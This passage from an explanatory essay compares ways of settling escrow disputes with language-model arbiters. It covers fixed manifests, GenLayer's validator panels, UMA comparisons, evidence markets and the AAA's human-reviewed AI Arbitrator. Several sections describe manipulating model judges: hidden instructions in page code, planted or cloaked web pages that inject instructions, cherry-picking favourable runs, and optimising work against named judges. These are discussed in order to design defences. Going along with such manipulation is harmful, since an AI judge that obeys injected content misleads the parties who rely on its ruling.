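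A manifest can prevent disputes as well as settle them. Running the models is cheap, so the seller can put the site through the agreed procedure before delivery and correct the typefaces if the result is FAIL. A contributor to the discussion who had used a model this way on a delivery contract reported that about 4% of cases changed verdict when rerun. These were the borderline, half-met cases that lead to disputes, so the acceptance test is less reliable for them.

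### Refusing an incomplete contract at the start

Before the parties commit any money, a program checks the manifest against a list of rules (fifteen in version 0.0.2). For example, every requirement that a model will judge must name an agreed prompt, and every measurement must have a declared source. If a manifest breaks a rule, the program lists the defects, and the contract is ineligible for this form of arbitration.

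The timing matters because neither side yet knows whom a gap would favour. A buyer and seller who discover in advance that they forgot to name a source for page-loading times can agree on one in a minute. During a dispute over slow pages, each will propose the source that helps them, and someone else will have to choose. Refusal leaves the parties without this protection if they go ahead anyway, but a contract that appeared to offer automatic arbitration and then failed to provide it would be worse, because the seller might have relied on it when agreeing to start work.

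### One set of votes, two payouts

Version 0.0.1 of the proposal claimed to settle in advance every choice that could affect the result. A contributor to the discussion disproved this using the proposal's sample website contract.

That contract asks each run for a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. If a judge's confidence on a requirement falls below 0.7, the default rule decides the requirement in the buyer's favour. But each judge runs five times, and the draft did not specify how to turn five confidence values into one. The contributor fixed these results for the first requirement and assumed that the site passed the other four:

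| Judge | Verdicts | Confidence values | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PASS, PASS, PASS, FAIL, FAIL | 0.99, 0.99, 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | PASS |
| 2 | PASS in all five runs | 0.99 in each | PASS |
| 3 | FAIL in all five runs | 0.99 in each | FAIL |

One developer might take the mean of the first judge's confidence values:

(0.99 + 0.99 + 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.69) / 5 = 0.81

This exceeds 0.7, so the judge's PASS stands. The requirement passes by two judges to one, the site scores 100, and the seller receives $2,000.

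Another developer might take the median of the five values, which is 0.69 and falls below the threshold. The default rule then counts the requirement as failed, and the site scores 75. Payment requires 80, so the buyer gets the $2,000 back.

Both programs follow the published rules and start from the same evidence, verdicts and confidence values. Randomness in the models plays no part, because the contributor froze their outputs before the calculation began. The choice of program therefore determines who wins. Specifying the median would not have been enough, because the draft also left open whether the two runs that voted FAIL should count towards the confidence of a PASS. If they are excluded, the median is 0.99 and the seller wins again.

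### Turning disagreement into "unresolved"

Version 0.0.2, dated September 14, 2026, still records confidence but no longer lets it affect the payout. The contributor who had reported the 4% figure distrusted these numbers because their judge had stated a confidence of 0.9 on items whose verdict changed in the next run. Gensyn is more hopeful and would let a model's confidence set the majority needed to overturn its verdict. Its argument holds only if nobody with a stake can influence the confidence and if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

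The new version measures doubt by disagreement. A manifest sets how many of a judge's runs may differ from the rest before that judge's finding becomes unresolved. All the judges must then agree, or the requirement is unresolved. In the counterexample, the third judge disagrees with the second, so the requirement is unresolved whatever the confidence values. The proposal's software tests this by shuffling the confidence values and checking that the payout stays the same.

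Version 0.0.2 also closes a gap in how a program reads the models' answers. The program accepts a verdict only from the last line of the output, in a set format, and treats anything else as an unresolved run, because interpreting a malformed answer would mean making a judgement of its own.

### The default rule as part of the price

Requiring unanimity gives the default rule much more work. Suppose each of three judges independently passes the brand-guide requirement with probability p. They all agree with probability

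p³ + (1 − p)³.

The requirement leaves 27% of cases unresolved when p is 0.9, and 75% when p is 0.5, as in an evenly balanced dispute. Real models often make the same errors, so they would agree more often than this, though possibly on the wrong answer.

If one website job in ten leads to an evenly balanced dispute, the default rule decides 7.5% of all jobs. On a $2,000 contract, a default that favours the seller instead of the buyer is worth an average of $150 per job to the seller. *RFC* therefore advises parties to negotiate the burden of proof and the policy for unresolved cases as carefully as the price.

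Version 0.0.2 offers only one such policy, which counts an unresolved requirement against whoever bears the burden of proof. A manifest that names any other policy fails the check. In the counterexample, the seller scores 75 and loses the money if the seller has to prove compliance, but the same votes give the seller 100 points and the full price if the buyer has to prove a defect.

Unanimity also makes the two sides' tasks unequal. When the default favours the buyer, one judge's dissent on the brand-guide requirement is enough for a refund, because the site loses 25 points and can score at most 75. The seller has to convince all three judges. That may suit a buyer who cannot inspect the work before paying, but it is harsh on a seller whose good work is hard to assess. The seller can offset the risk mainly by charging more.

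### Preparing the evidence for a model

The counting rules take the models' verdicts as given, but those verdicts depend on the input the models receive. A program first has to convert the website into text or images. If it extracts all the text from the page's code, the model will receive the seller's hidden instruction but not the typefaces, which are the subject of the dispute, so it may be unable to answer the question. A screenshot shows the typefaces and leaves out the hidden line.

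Version 0.0.2 requires a manifest to identify the exact program used for any substantial conversion and to keep both the original evidence and the converted copy. Either party can then repeat the conversion and compare the results. A signature alone would give less protection. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes its signed record of a transformation as the signer's assertion that the transformation took place, not proof that it did.

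Fixing a source in advance can also lock in its mistakes. Hall, writing for a16z crypto, describes a market on when a US government shutdown would end. Under a rule that everyone could read beforehand, the market paid out according to the Office of Personnel Management's website. The president signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website did not change until the next day, so people who had correctly bet on November 12 lost.

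### Twenty runs, five submitted

Another contributor asked what would stop the arbiter's operator from making 20 runs and submitting the five that favoured one side. Each output would be genuine, and the counting would follow the manifest exactly.

An operator can pick favorable runs because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, observed this even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. Suppose a judge wrongly passes the defective website in 20% of runs, independently each time. If the operator makes five runs and submits them all, the majority will be PASS about 6% of the time. If the operator makes 20 runs and chooses which five to submit, only three need to be PASS, which happens about 79% of the time. The buyer could rerun the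 judge and see mostly FAIL, but that would not prove which five runs the operator should have submitted.

The proposal's author first considered linking each run to the results of the runs before it, so that nobody could alter the sequence unnoticed. This fails because an operator who dislikes the sequence can discard all of it and start again. The author now favours a contributor's suggestion of giving every permitted run an identifier before any result exists:

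run_id = H(manifest_hash, dispute_id, requirement_id, judge_id, run_index)

H is a hash function, which turns its inputs into a short fingerprint that changes if any input changes. Three judges with five runs each produce 15 identifiers for one disputed requirement. A verdict counts only if the operator can tie it to one of these identifiers. A completed run uses up its identifier even if the answer is unreadable, because otherwise an operator could provoke unreadable answers to get another try.

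The parties still need a way to prove which output belongs to which identifier. They could run an open model on software that always gives the same output for the same input, so the operator would gain nothing by repeating a run. One contributor estimated that such software reduces a system's processing capacity by 34–60% or more. Alternatively, the parties could use secure hardware that certifies what it ran, or the company hosting the model could sign a receipt containing the identifier and a fingerprint of the output.

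The contributor who had suggested the identifiers then showed that such receipts are not enough. The company could run the same identifier twice and sign both results, giving the operator two authentic receipts to choose from. Even if the company signed only one result, an operator who disliked it could hide it, report a timeout and request another attempt, since nobody else would have seen the company's receipt.

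The contributor proposes that the company sign a claim when it accepts a run, before computing the answer, and refuse a second claim for the same attempt. The claim would also fix the exact evidence, prompt and settings. One final receipt must follow, and others must be able to check whether a result exists. Another attempt would be allowed only if the company itself confirmed, or equivalent proof showed, that the run produced no result. The operator must also be unable to reopen the dispute under a new number, because that would generate new identifiers.

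A contributor who runs an automated review service has built part of this. The service numbers each request and links it to earlier ones before computing a verdict, and about every 15 minutes it anchors the records to the Bitcoin blockchain. Deleting an accepted request would leave a visible gap. The service has no record of a request that fails before acceptance, so the contributor added an optional record signed by the sender, which proves only that the sender tried. *Disclosure Evidence* notes a related weakness in sets of receipts. A set still passes its internal checks after receipts are removed from the end, and detecting the loss requires information from outside the set.

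As of September 22, 2026, the run identifiers were still a proposal for version 0.0.3. The protection they offer would depend on which model is the judge. A buyer can check a reproducible open model independently, but with a hosted model both parties have to trust the hosting company to enforce the single attempt. If the company offers no suitable proof, the proposed rules would bar its model from judging.

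### A complete procedure can still be a bad one

*RFC* accepts that passing the checks shows only that a procedure is complete and a program can carry it out, not that the procedure is fair. A buyer with more bargaining power could insist on a vague rubric, place the burden of proof on the seller and still produce a valid manifest. Few people buying or selling a $2,000 website would study such a document. Hall suggests that well-tested combinations of model and prompt could become standard defaults, which would spare the parties some of that work but give considerable influence to whoever writes the defaults.

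Publishing the test also lets the seller work towards it. Contributors regard this as normal for an acceptance test, provided that passing it means the work is good. But a seller could run the named judges on hundreds of versions of the site and deliver one that passes, even though a visitor who knew the brand would see that it was wrong.

Fixing the rubric also does not ensure that a model applies it. In an experiment reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion used to judge two models' answers in 1,000 health conversations. The judge's verdicts should have reversed too, but they did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of the other's. A judge that ignores its criterion this often could follow every step of a manifest and still decide the case on grounds the parties never agreed to.

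A contract may also name as judge a model version that its provider withdraws nine months later, before any dispute arises. Recording the model's version or fingerprint identifies it but does not keep it available. Version 0.0.2 therefore requires every manifest to list fallbacks, including for models that the parties host themselves. Listing a fallback avoids an argument over which model to use instead, but the seller may have tested the site only against the original judge. If the fallback is known to be stricter, the buyer has a reason to delay a complaint until the original model is gone, unless the contract sets a deadline for disputes.

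## The case for an arbiter that gathers its own evidence

Even when a buyer and a seller agree on every step of a procedure, the arbiter may lack the fact that decides the case. Suppose the website agreement requires the site to follow the buyer's current brand guide, and a new guide published halfway through the job permits the second typeface. If the buyer submits only the old guide and the seller doesn't know about the change, an arbiter confined to their documents will probably order a refund. An arbiter that can open the buyer's public brand page will find the new guide and release the $2,000.

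### What a closed record leaves out

Courts can order a party to hand over documents and penalise a refusal. An escrow contract cannot, and the opposing party usually doesn't know that a missing document exists. An arbiter that can search has a way to find the document without relying on the party who would lose by producing it.

Many disputes also depend on facts that neither party controls. If the seller delivered two days late and blames an outage at the hosting company, that company's status page is better evidence than the parties' competing statements. A closed record can include the page only if a party thinks to submit it.

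The parties may also differ in how well they prepare. A buyer who commissions fifty websites a year can keep dated screenshots and a standard complaint form, while a freelancer in a first dispute may send one angry paragraph. A model that reads only these submissions is partly judging how well each side writes. Letting the arbiter search for evidence reduces the better-prepared party's advantage, although a party with more resources can also publish pages for the arbiter to find.

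### A leader, a panel and appeals

GenLayer, the blockchain project behind Internet Court, builds this kind of search into its contracts. GenLayer describes them as programs that can read live websites and call language models directly. The computers that run them are called validators, and their operators can choose different models. According to GenLayer, a case goes through these steps:

1. One validator, the leader, runs the contract. In the website dispute, it would fetch the site, put the question to its model and propose a result such as "refund".
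2. The other validators carry out the task independently and submit encrypted votes, so they cannot copy one another.
3. The leader reveals its data, and the validators reveal their votes.
4. If a majority agrees with the leader, the network accepts the result. Otherwise a new leader may try.
5. Anyone can appeal during a set period. After that, the result is permanent.

Two models rarely produce identical text, so the contract's developer has to define what counts as agreement. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* sets out several tests:

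| Test | Condition for accepting the leader's result |
|---|---|
| Strict equality | Every validator produces exactly the same output |
| Field matching | The decision is the same, though the reasoning may differ |
| Numeric tolerance | The numbers differ by no more than a set margin |
| Comparison by a model | A model finds two answers equivalent under a stated principle |
| Check against the source | A validator judges the leader's answer against the same source without writing its own |

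For decisions about money, GenLayer recommends that validators almost always work out the answer themselves and compare it with the leader's. It warns developers against checking only the format of the leader's answer. "Refund" is a valid menu entry whatever the facts of the case, so a format check would let one dishonest leader decide the outcome.

The choice of test can also affect how much a party is paid. The contract receives the leader's figure, not an average. If the website contract paid $200 for each point on a ten-point quality scale and allowed a one-point difference, a leader could report 7 when every other validator found 8, and the seller would lose $200. Comparison by a model leaves more room for variation, because each operator can customise the comparison prompt. GenLayer presents this as an advantage, since operators can improve the prompt without changing the contract.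 Supporters of a fixed procedure would object that the parties cannot know in advance which prompts will decide whether two answers match.

According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, a party appeals by posting a bond, a deposit it may lose. New validators first decide whether the case should be reconsidered. If so, a new leader produces a new result, and the original and new validators vote on it together. The panel doubles in each further round until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. A successful appellant receives a reward.

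GenLayer justifies larger panels with Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to independent judges who are each more likely to be right than wrong. If each of five judges is right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. But five models that read the same false page may all make the same mistake. If the page reduces each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 32% of the time, even if their errors are otherwise independent, and a larger panel would be right even less often.

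### A fixed menu with open evidence

An arbiter that searches can still have a fixed menu. In one of GenLayer's code samples, the model receives a single source address and a list of possible outcomes, and it must choose one of the outcomes or answer "UNDETERMINED". The sample then stores whatever outcome the validators accept and does not check it against the list. A developer who wants the contract to enforce the menu has to add that check.

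An accepted answer of "UNDETERMINED" also differs from a failed vote. If the validators cannot agree, the network marks the transaction as undetermined and leaves the contract's records unchanged. The $2,000 would stay in escrow unless the contract had a deadline after which the default rule applied.

It is unclear how much of this system handles real disputes. GenLayer (2025) announced a test network called Asimov in June 2025 as a step towards a main network, and developers can already write and test contracts with the company's tools. Internet Court, which The Sociable calls an open standard, followed in July 2026. COIN360 reports that the GenLayer Foundation did not confirm whether the court's rulings would be binding or could release money from escrow. Unchained's introduction to a podcast interview with GenLayer's Albert Castellana mentions panels of up to 1,500 validators but describes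 the system as not yet live.

GenLayer itself is more confident. Its *Optimistic Democracy* promises results in under an hour, typically for less than a dollar, but gives no data from disputes over real money. In its *FAQ*, the company describes its role as a first stage of dispute resolution that complements the courts.

### 259 disputed bets

Polymarket, a prediction market, already settles disputes on open evidence, but with people as the arbiters. It uses a system called UMA, in which someone proposes the outcome of a bet and posts a bond. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, it becomes final, and most questions are settled this way. If someone does challenge it, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the answer, with votes weighted by the tokens they have staked. GenLayer, a competitor, claims that disputes can take up to 98 hours and cost between $4,000 and $100,000.

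One dispute concerned whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. People proposed both "Yes" and "No", and both proposals drew challenges. The token holders settled on "No" in a market with more than $200 million in trading. Some traders complained that a few large holders had too much power, but UMA's co-founder denied that anyone had manipulated the vote. Everyone could see the photographs, so more searching would not have settled what "suit" meant.

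Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether models that search the web would reach the same decisions as UMA. From 140,582 Polymarket events, they identified 558 that users had disputed, of which 259 had reached a final resolution. They gave five models each market's rules and told them to use only information available before UMA's decision. Each model answered every question three times, and they used its majority answer.

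| Model | Agreement with UMA | Same answer in all three runs | Same answer in two runs | Three different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% | 12.36% | 0% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% | 3.86% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.03% | 95.75% | 4.25% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% | 34.36% | 1.54% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% | 13.51% | 0.39% |

The three leading models were close, matching UMA on 232, 231 and 228 questions. More stable models did not always agree with UMA more often. GPT-4o Search Preview repeated its own answers far more often than GPT-4o but matched UMA on 18 fewer questions. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models might score differently.

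Wen and colleagues treat UMA's decision as the correct answer, although they acknowledge that a small group of token holders could influence a vote. Suppose every question had only two possible answers and UMA was wrong on 13 of the 259, or about 5%. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA 27 times. If those disagreements included all of UMA's mistakes, DeepSeek was right on 245 questions, or 94.6%. If DeepSeek instead repeated all 13 mistakes, it was right on only 219, or 84.6%. The study does not report how often UMA decided each way. If most disputed questions ended in "No", a program that always answered "No" would also have scored well.

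The date restriction was only an instruction in the prompt. A model could still open a page updated after the vote, or an article reporting the result. It might also have learned the outcome in training. Any of these would raise agreement without showing that the model could have decided the case at the time.

The researchers also asked four models to predict from the rules which markets would lead to disputes. The best model was right 57% of the time on a balanced set of 1,098 markets, against 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues infer that disputes arise mainly from changing facts and conflicting reports, which supports the case for searching. But the models may have missed ambiguities that a lawyer would notice. And because every model in the main test was meant to search, we cannot tell from the study whether searching improved the answers.

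### Staking money on better evidence

An arbiter can also pay other people to find what it missed. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which traders submit evidence as well as bets, and the evidence can determine the outcome. A language model decides whether to admit each item and gives its reasons. It should reject anything irrelevant, false or duplicated.

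For a limited time, traders can bid for the right to challenge that decision by offering a stake. The winner must submit a written counter-argument. The same model then reviews the evidence, its first decision and the counter-argument. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back and a small reward from the market's fees. Otherwise the challenger loses the stake. The researchers chose a model as the judge because traders judging one another's evidence would favour their own bets.

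Hossain and colleagues expect that a trader will gain nothing by challenging the model without reason to think it was wrong, but that expectation does not carry over to escrow. If a seller about to lose $2,000 could reopen the case by staking $50, a challenge would pay off whenever the chance of reversal exceeded about 2.4%. A larger stake would discourage weak challenges but could also exclude a poorer party with a strong case.

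The paper also proves a limit on how much a trader can gain by withholding evidence. The market closes after K items. If a share θᵢ of them supports outcome i, the market selects that outcome at random with probability

exp(θᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(θⱼ/τ), with the sum taken over every outcome j.

The setting τ controls how strongly the evidence counts. For a trader with m of the K items, withholding some of them changes the trader's predicted probabilities by at most m/(τK) in total. With five items out of 100 and τ = 1, the limit is 0.05.

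In a dispute between two people, each side may hold half the evidence, which raises the limit to 0.5. Setting τ to 1 would also be unacceptable for escrow, because the seller would win only 73% of the time even if every item supported the seller. Lowering τ makes the evidence more decisive but weakens the limit on withholding. The result therefore depends on a crowd of traders, each holding a small part of the evidence. The work is theoretical, and its authors, several of whom are at Gensyn, acknowledge that the model judge remains a central point of failure.

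### Pages that change and pages that lie

An arbiter that reads live pages may not see what the parties saw. GenLayer's *Web Access* warns that the leader and the other validators fetch pages separately and may receive different data. It advises developers to compare details that rarely change, such as an account's identifier, and to ignore follower counts. It also suggests comparing a summary, such as whether all software tests passed.

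This advice does not help when the disputed fact changes. The seller controls the website and can repair its typefaces after the buyer complains. If the leader reads the old version and the other validators read the repaired one, they will reject the leader's correct finding that the delivered site was defective. If the panel orders a refund, the seller can make the repair and appeal, and the new leader will then fetch a page that complies.

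Pages can also be false from the start. For far less than $2,000, a seller could publish an article claiming that the second typeface belongs to the buyer's brand. A website can show automated visitors something that human readers never see. Using several validators makes it more likely that one will notice a difference between versions, but this doesn't help if they all receive the same false page. Every page the arbiter opens also gives someone a chance to inject instructions.

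A ruling is harder to check later if the pages the model read have changed. In Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, Gensyn claims that its software gives identical results on any supported hardware and issues a receipt that lets anyone repeat a decision. But repeating a decision requires the original input. If a page has changed and nobody kept a copy, running the same model again will not show whether the ruling was justified.

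### Evidence that arrives after the decision

Searching also raises the question of when to stop. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Settlement Flags after Late Evidence and Process Restart*, define a rule for admitting documents at a cutoff time t. It uses the document's fingerprint, H(b), which must match an expected fingerprint, h. It also uses the time a, when someone acquired the document, and the publication time p, if known. The program admits the document only if

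H(b) = h, a ≤ t, and p ≤ t when p is known.

The researchers tested the rule in a simulated investment account with no model arbiter. They ran 504 invented histories through two programs. Some histories included two reports of the same payment with the same amount but different payment dates. One program checked the identifier and the amount but not the date, and it missed all 54 date conflicts. In 27 of these, the report with the later date arrived first, and the program then used the earlier date to credit $4 too soon. A monitor that checked status flags, saved files and the number of purchases approved all 54. The other program handled every history correctly. The researchers wrote both programs and the expected answers, and invented cases cannot show how often such errors happen in practice.

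An escrow operator could make a similar mistake by treating "settled" as proof that the evidence was consistent. If the new brand guide turns up after a refund, the operator should record the conflict even if the refund stands. Liu and colleagues note that a system that accepts official corrections needs separate rules for reversing earlier entries. A smart contract generally cannot take money back once it has left escrow, so any correction has to come before the payout. The contract can hold the $2,000 until the appeal period ends. After that, the seller would have to use the new guide in a claim elsewhere.

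The rule needs some changes for an arbiter that searches for evidence. The parties can record the brand guide's fingerprint when they sign, but they can't do this for a page the arbiter hasn't found yet, so the arbiter would have to record the fingerprint when it first saves the page. The rule also admits a document with no publication date if someone acquired it in time. For web evidence, the parties might require a dated copy from an independent archive.

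### Closing the search before judgment

The parties could limit the search to named sources. The website agreement might allow the arbiter to consult only the buyer's brand page and the hosting company's status page. This keeps out planted articles and still lets the arbiter find a new guide that neither party submitted. But a named source can be slow or wrong. Some traders lost winning bets on the end of a shutdown because of a government website. The buyer also controls the brand page and could change it after receiving the site.

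Dated snapshots address that risk. A program saves the brand page when the parties sign and again at delivery, and records the fingerprint of each copy. Every run of the arbiter then reads the same text. Someone still has to make the copies honestly. Several validators could each save the page, but advertisements or timestamps would give honest copies different fingerprints. The validators would need to compare the relevant passage and then agree on one complete copy to keep.

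The parties could also allow a broader search that ends before anyone judges the case. For three days after the complaint, a search program could look for every version of the brand guide published before delivery. Both parties would receive copies and have three more days to point out errors or supply missing pages. The record would then close, and an arbiter without web access would choose from the menu. Publication and collection would need separate cutoffs, because a guide published before delivery could count even if the program found it during the dispute, while one published after delivery could not change what the seller had agreed to build.

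This procedure adds six days, and the parties still have to agree on search terms, because searching for "evidence that the typeface is permitted" will return different pages from searching for "brand guide". But it lets both parties answer new evidence before it affects the payout. Hossain and colleagues' challenge procedure could run during the comment period and require a stake only for repeated objections.

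### The same disputes on closed and open records

A direct test would give an arbiter each dispute three times, once with only the parties' documents, once with live web access, and once with a record that closes after a search. The model, prompt and action menu would stay the same. To know the right outcome in each dispute, researchers could commission websites with deliberate defects. In some disputes, one party would withhold a decisive document. In others, someone would plant a false web page, and the rest would involve neither.

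Real disputes could supplement these. Experts with no bets on the outcome could decide the 259 Polymarket questions without seeing UMA's votes. The models would need training that ended before the events and a web archive frozen at the time of each dispute, since telling them to ignore later information would not be enough.

The most useful comparison would count the cases in which the two methods gave different results. Suppose live search corrected 24 wrong rulings in 200 disputes and made 10 correct rulings wrong. Accuracy would rise by seven percentage points. If search were equally likely to help or harm in each of those 34 cases, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in 40.

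The average effect of searching on accuracy would depend on how many disputes involved withheld documents or planted pages, so researchers should report each group separately. Searching might, for example, raise accuracy by 30 points when a document was withheld, lower it by 20 when someone had planted a page, and have no effect otherwise. Overall accuracy would then rise by two points for an operator with documents withheld in 10% of disputes and pages planted in 5%. If those two percentages were reversed, it would fall by half a point.

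## The case for leaving the final decision to people

A fixed menu, an agreed procedure or a wider search for evidence may limit the harm a model can do, but no person has to explain a wrong ruling. Supporters of human decision-making would let a model summarise and analyse the documents and propose an outcome. They want a named person to make the decision and answer for it, especially when the sum is large or the parties disagree about what happened.

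In *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association argues that AI lacks a human arbitrator's professional responsibility and institutional accountability, and that a faster process is no better if the parties don't trust it. But human arbitrators' accountability is limited too. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), arbitrators must disclose conflicts of interest and can be disqualified for bias or lack of diligence, but the parties agree that neither the arbitrator nor the association is liable for any act or omission. A seller who wrongly loses $2,000 will know who decided the case but cannot recover the money from that person.

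Contested facts are another reason to involve a person. Suppose the website's seller claims that the buyer approved the second typeface by phone, and the buyer denies it. A human arbitrator who can question both may notice that one account keeps changing. This argument applies only if the arbitrator hears the parties, but the association's AI service works from documents alone.

### From filing to award

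The service, called the AI Arbitrator, opened on November 3, 2025, for two-party construction disputes, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association has since extended it to other commercial disputes. A case goes through these steps:

1. **Consent.** The claimant pays $2,500 and files the claim. The other party has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets the fee back, and any existing agreement to use the association's arbitration sends the case to the ordinary process. By joining, both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator will review and finalise.
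2. **Submissions.** Each side files its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and checks the model's summaries of them. The model and the arbitrator may consider only what the parties have submitted.
3. **Appointment.** The software selects one arbitrator from the association's roster. A party can object on grounds such as bias.
4. **Case summary.** The model produces an account of the whole dispute with a timeline. The parties can comment on it, and the arbitrator receives their comments.
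5. **Analysis.** The arbitrator reviews and edits the model's list of key issues. The model then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can respond to the analysis.
6. **Award.** The model drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, and afterwards the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

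In the website dispute, the seller could use the comments to point out that the wrong typeface appears on three of the forty pages. But according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties see neither the analysis of the key issues nor the draft award. If the model treated three pages as a serious breach, the seller couldn't object, and only the arbitrator could catch the mistake.

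LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) reports that the human arbitrator sees organised summaries, a complete draft award and links to the source documents. The arbitrator's changes are also used to improve the system. But if the arbitrator approves a wrong draft, the system gets no correction.

### What the savings figures measure

The American Arbitration Association claims that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35 to 45% and resolves disputes 20 to 25% faster, but it does not say how many cases these percentages are based on. On October 13, 2025, three weeks before the service opened, the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed similar figures to "early testing", so they began as test results. The association later described them as early results without saying whether it had measured them again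 on real disputes.

Its time projections also vary. Akin Gump reports that the association expected an award in 30 to 45 days, compared with the usual 60 to 75 for a low-value case decided on documents. That would be a saving of 40 to 50%, about twice the published claim. The rules allow ten business days for each of four stages: the response, the claimant's submission, the other side's submission and the claimant's reply. If the parties use all this time, the comment stage begins only after eight weeks. A 45-day award therefore depends on the parties filing early as well as on a fast model.

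Neither percentage shows whether the awards are right. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. A low rate of changes could mean that the drafts were good or that the arbitrators didn't check them closely.

### Calling a person for some cases

Having people review every case takes the most effort where they are least needed, so some designers reserve them for difficult cases. *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) specifies a system for judging work done by AI agents. The contract determines which checks a job needs. These can include language models, human arbiters, and programs that test a numerical limit or verify receipts. Each check returns a verdict, a level of confidence and the kind of evidence it relied on. The system gives more weight to verdicts based on stronger evidence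 and has rules for resolving conflicts and escalating cases.

A person in this system does not necessarily make the final decision. The contract sets a minimum standard of evidence for any financially significant payment. If the website agreement ruled out a seller's unsupported statements, a human arbiter who believed the seller's account of the phone call could not release the $2,000 on that basis alone. The payment instruction also remains provisional until the system has resolved any conflicts, the verdict has reached the required confidence and the appeal period has ended.

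Arbitova sends cases below 0.85 confidence to a human reviewer but offers less protection after a decision. By Arbitova's own account, its arbiter works only on a test network and has not yet handled real disputes. A party who thinks a ruling is wrong can contact the team on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the team may compensate the loser from its fee account but cannot reverse the payout. The threshold also depends on the model reporting low confidence when it is wrong. If the model misreads the brand guide and reports a confidence of 0.95, no person reviews the case before the payout.

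In Canada, ADR Chambers (2026) has a person review every award but describes a narrower task for that person than the American association does. Its small-claims service, aiADR, makes findings of fact and law and reaches a decision. A human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound before the company releases the award. The company advertises a fixed fee and a process that takes less than two months.

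### What the law requires of the person

The European Union's AI Act can classify AI systems used in arbitration as high-risk, though it does not prohibit them. The category covers AI that helps a court interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or that is used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. An explanatory recital limits the second group to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. A model that drafts binding awards fits this description closely. Software that only sorts the files probably falls under the Act's exception for narrow procedural tasks. A ruling that decides who is entitled to $2,000 in escrow looks much like arbitration, though the escrow operator might argue that it is merely carrying out a contract.

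The Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand the output, disregard it and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027.

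European data-protection law already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect individuals. It allows exceptions, for example where a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then usually demand human intervention. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a ruling signed by an arbitrator might still count as automated if the arbitrator nearly always adopts the model's draft, though the case did not concern arbitration.

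In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act lets courts set aside an award on a few grounds, including misconduct and arbitrators exceeding their powers. Misreading the evidence is normally not enough. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the New York lawyer Omer Er predicts that losing parties may allege that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision to the AI. The association's consent clause would weaken that argument, because both parties agreed to a preliminary decision by the AI.

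A losing party would also struggle to prove that the arbitrator had simply signed the draft. The parties never see the draft, and under the rules they promise not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses. In April 2025, a consumer named LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an award in favour of the games company Valve, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write it. His evidence was indirect. The arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for an article, and LaPaglia claimed that the award referred to facts that were not in the record.

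Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported in February that California had moved closer to prohibiting arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* show that its AI Arbitrator was not available for binding arbitration in the state by July, but give no reason. Under a ban on delegation, courts would still have to decide how much of a model's draft an arbitrator could use before it counted as delegating the decision.

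### Whether reviewers correct a draft or approve it

A human signature protects the parties only if the person signing notices when the draft is wrong. Medicine offers a close comparison. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases and diagnostic advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors whose advice contained no deliberate errors averaged 84.9% on their diagnoses, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. The doctors could ignore the advice, and some evidently did, but their training did not fully protect them. The association also trains its arbitrators to review AI analyses, and it cannot assume that this training is enough.

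Reviewers can also spoil a correct draft. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI. Most of the experiments predate current language models, but they suggest that a reviewer's skill relative to the model matters more than simply having a reviewer.

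A small calculation shows why. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong draft, and s the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. The share of wrong final decisions is

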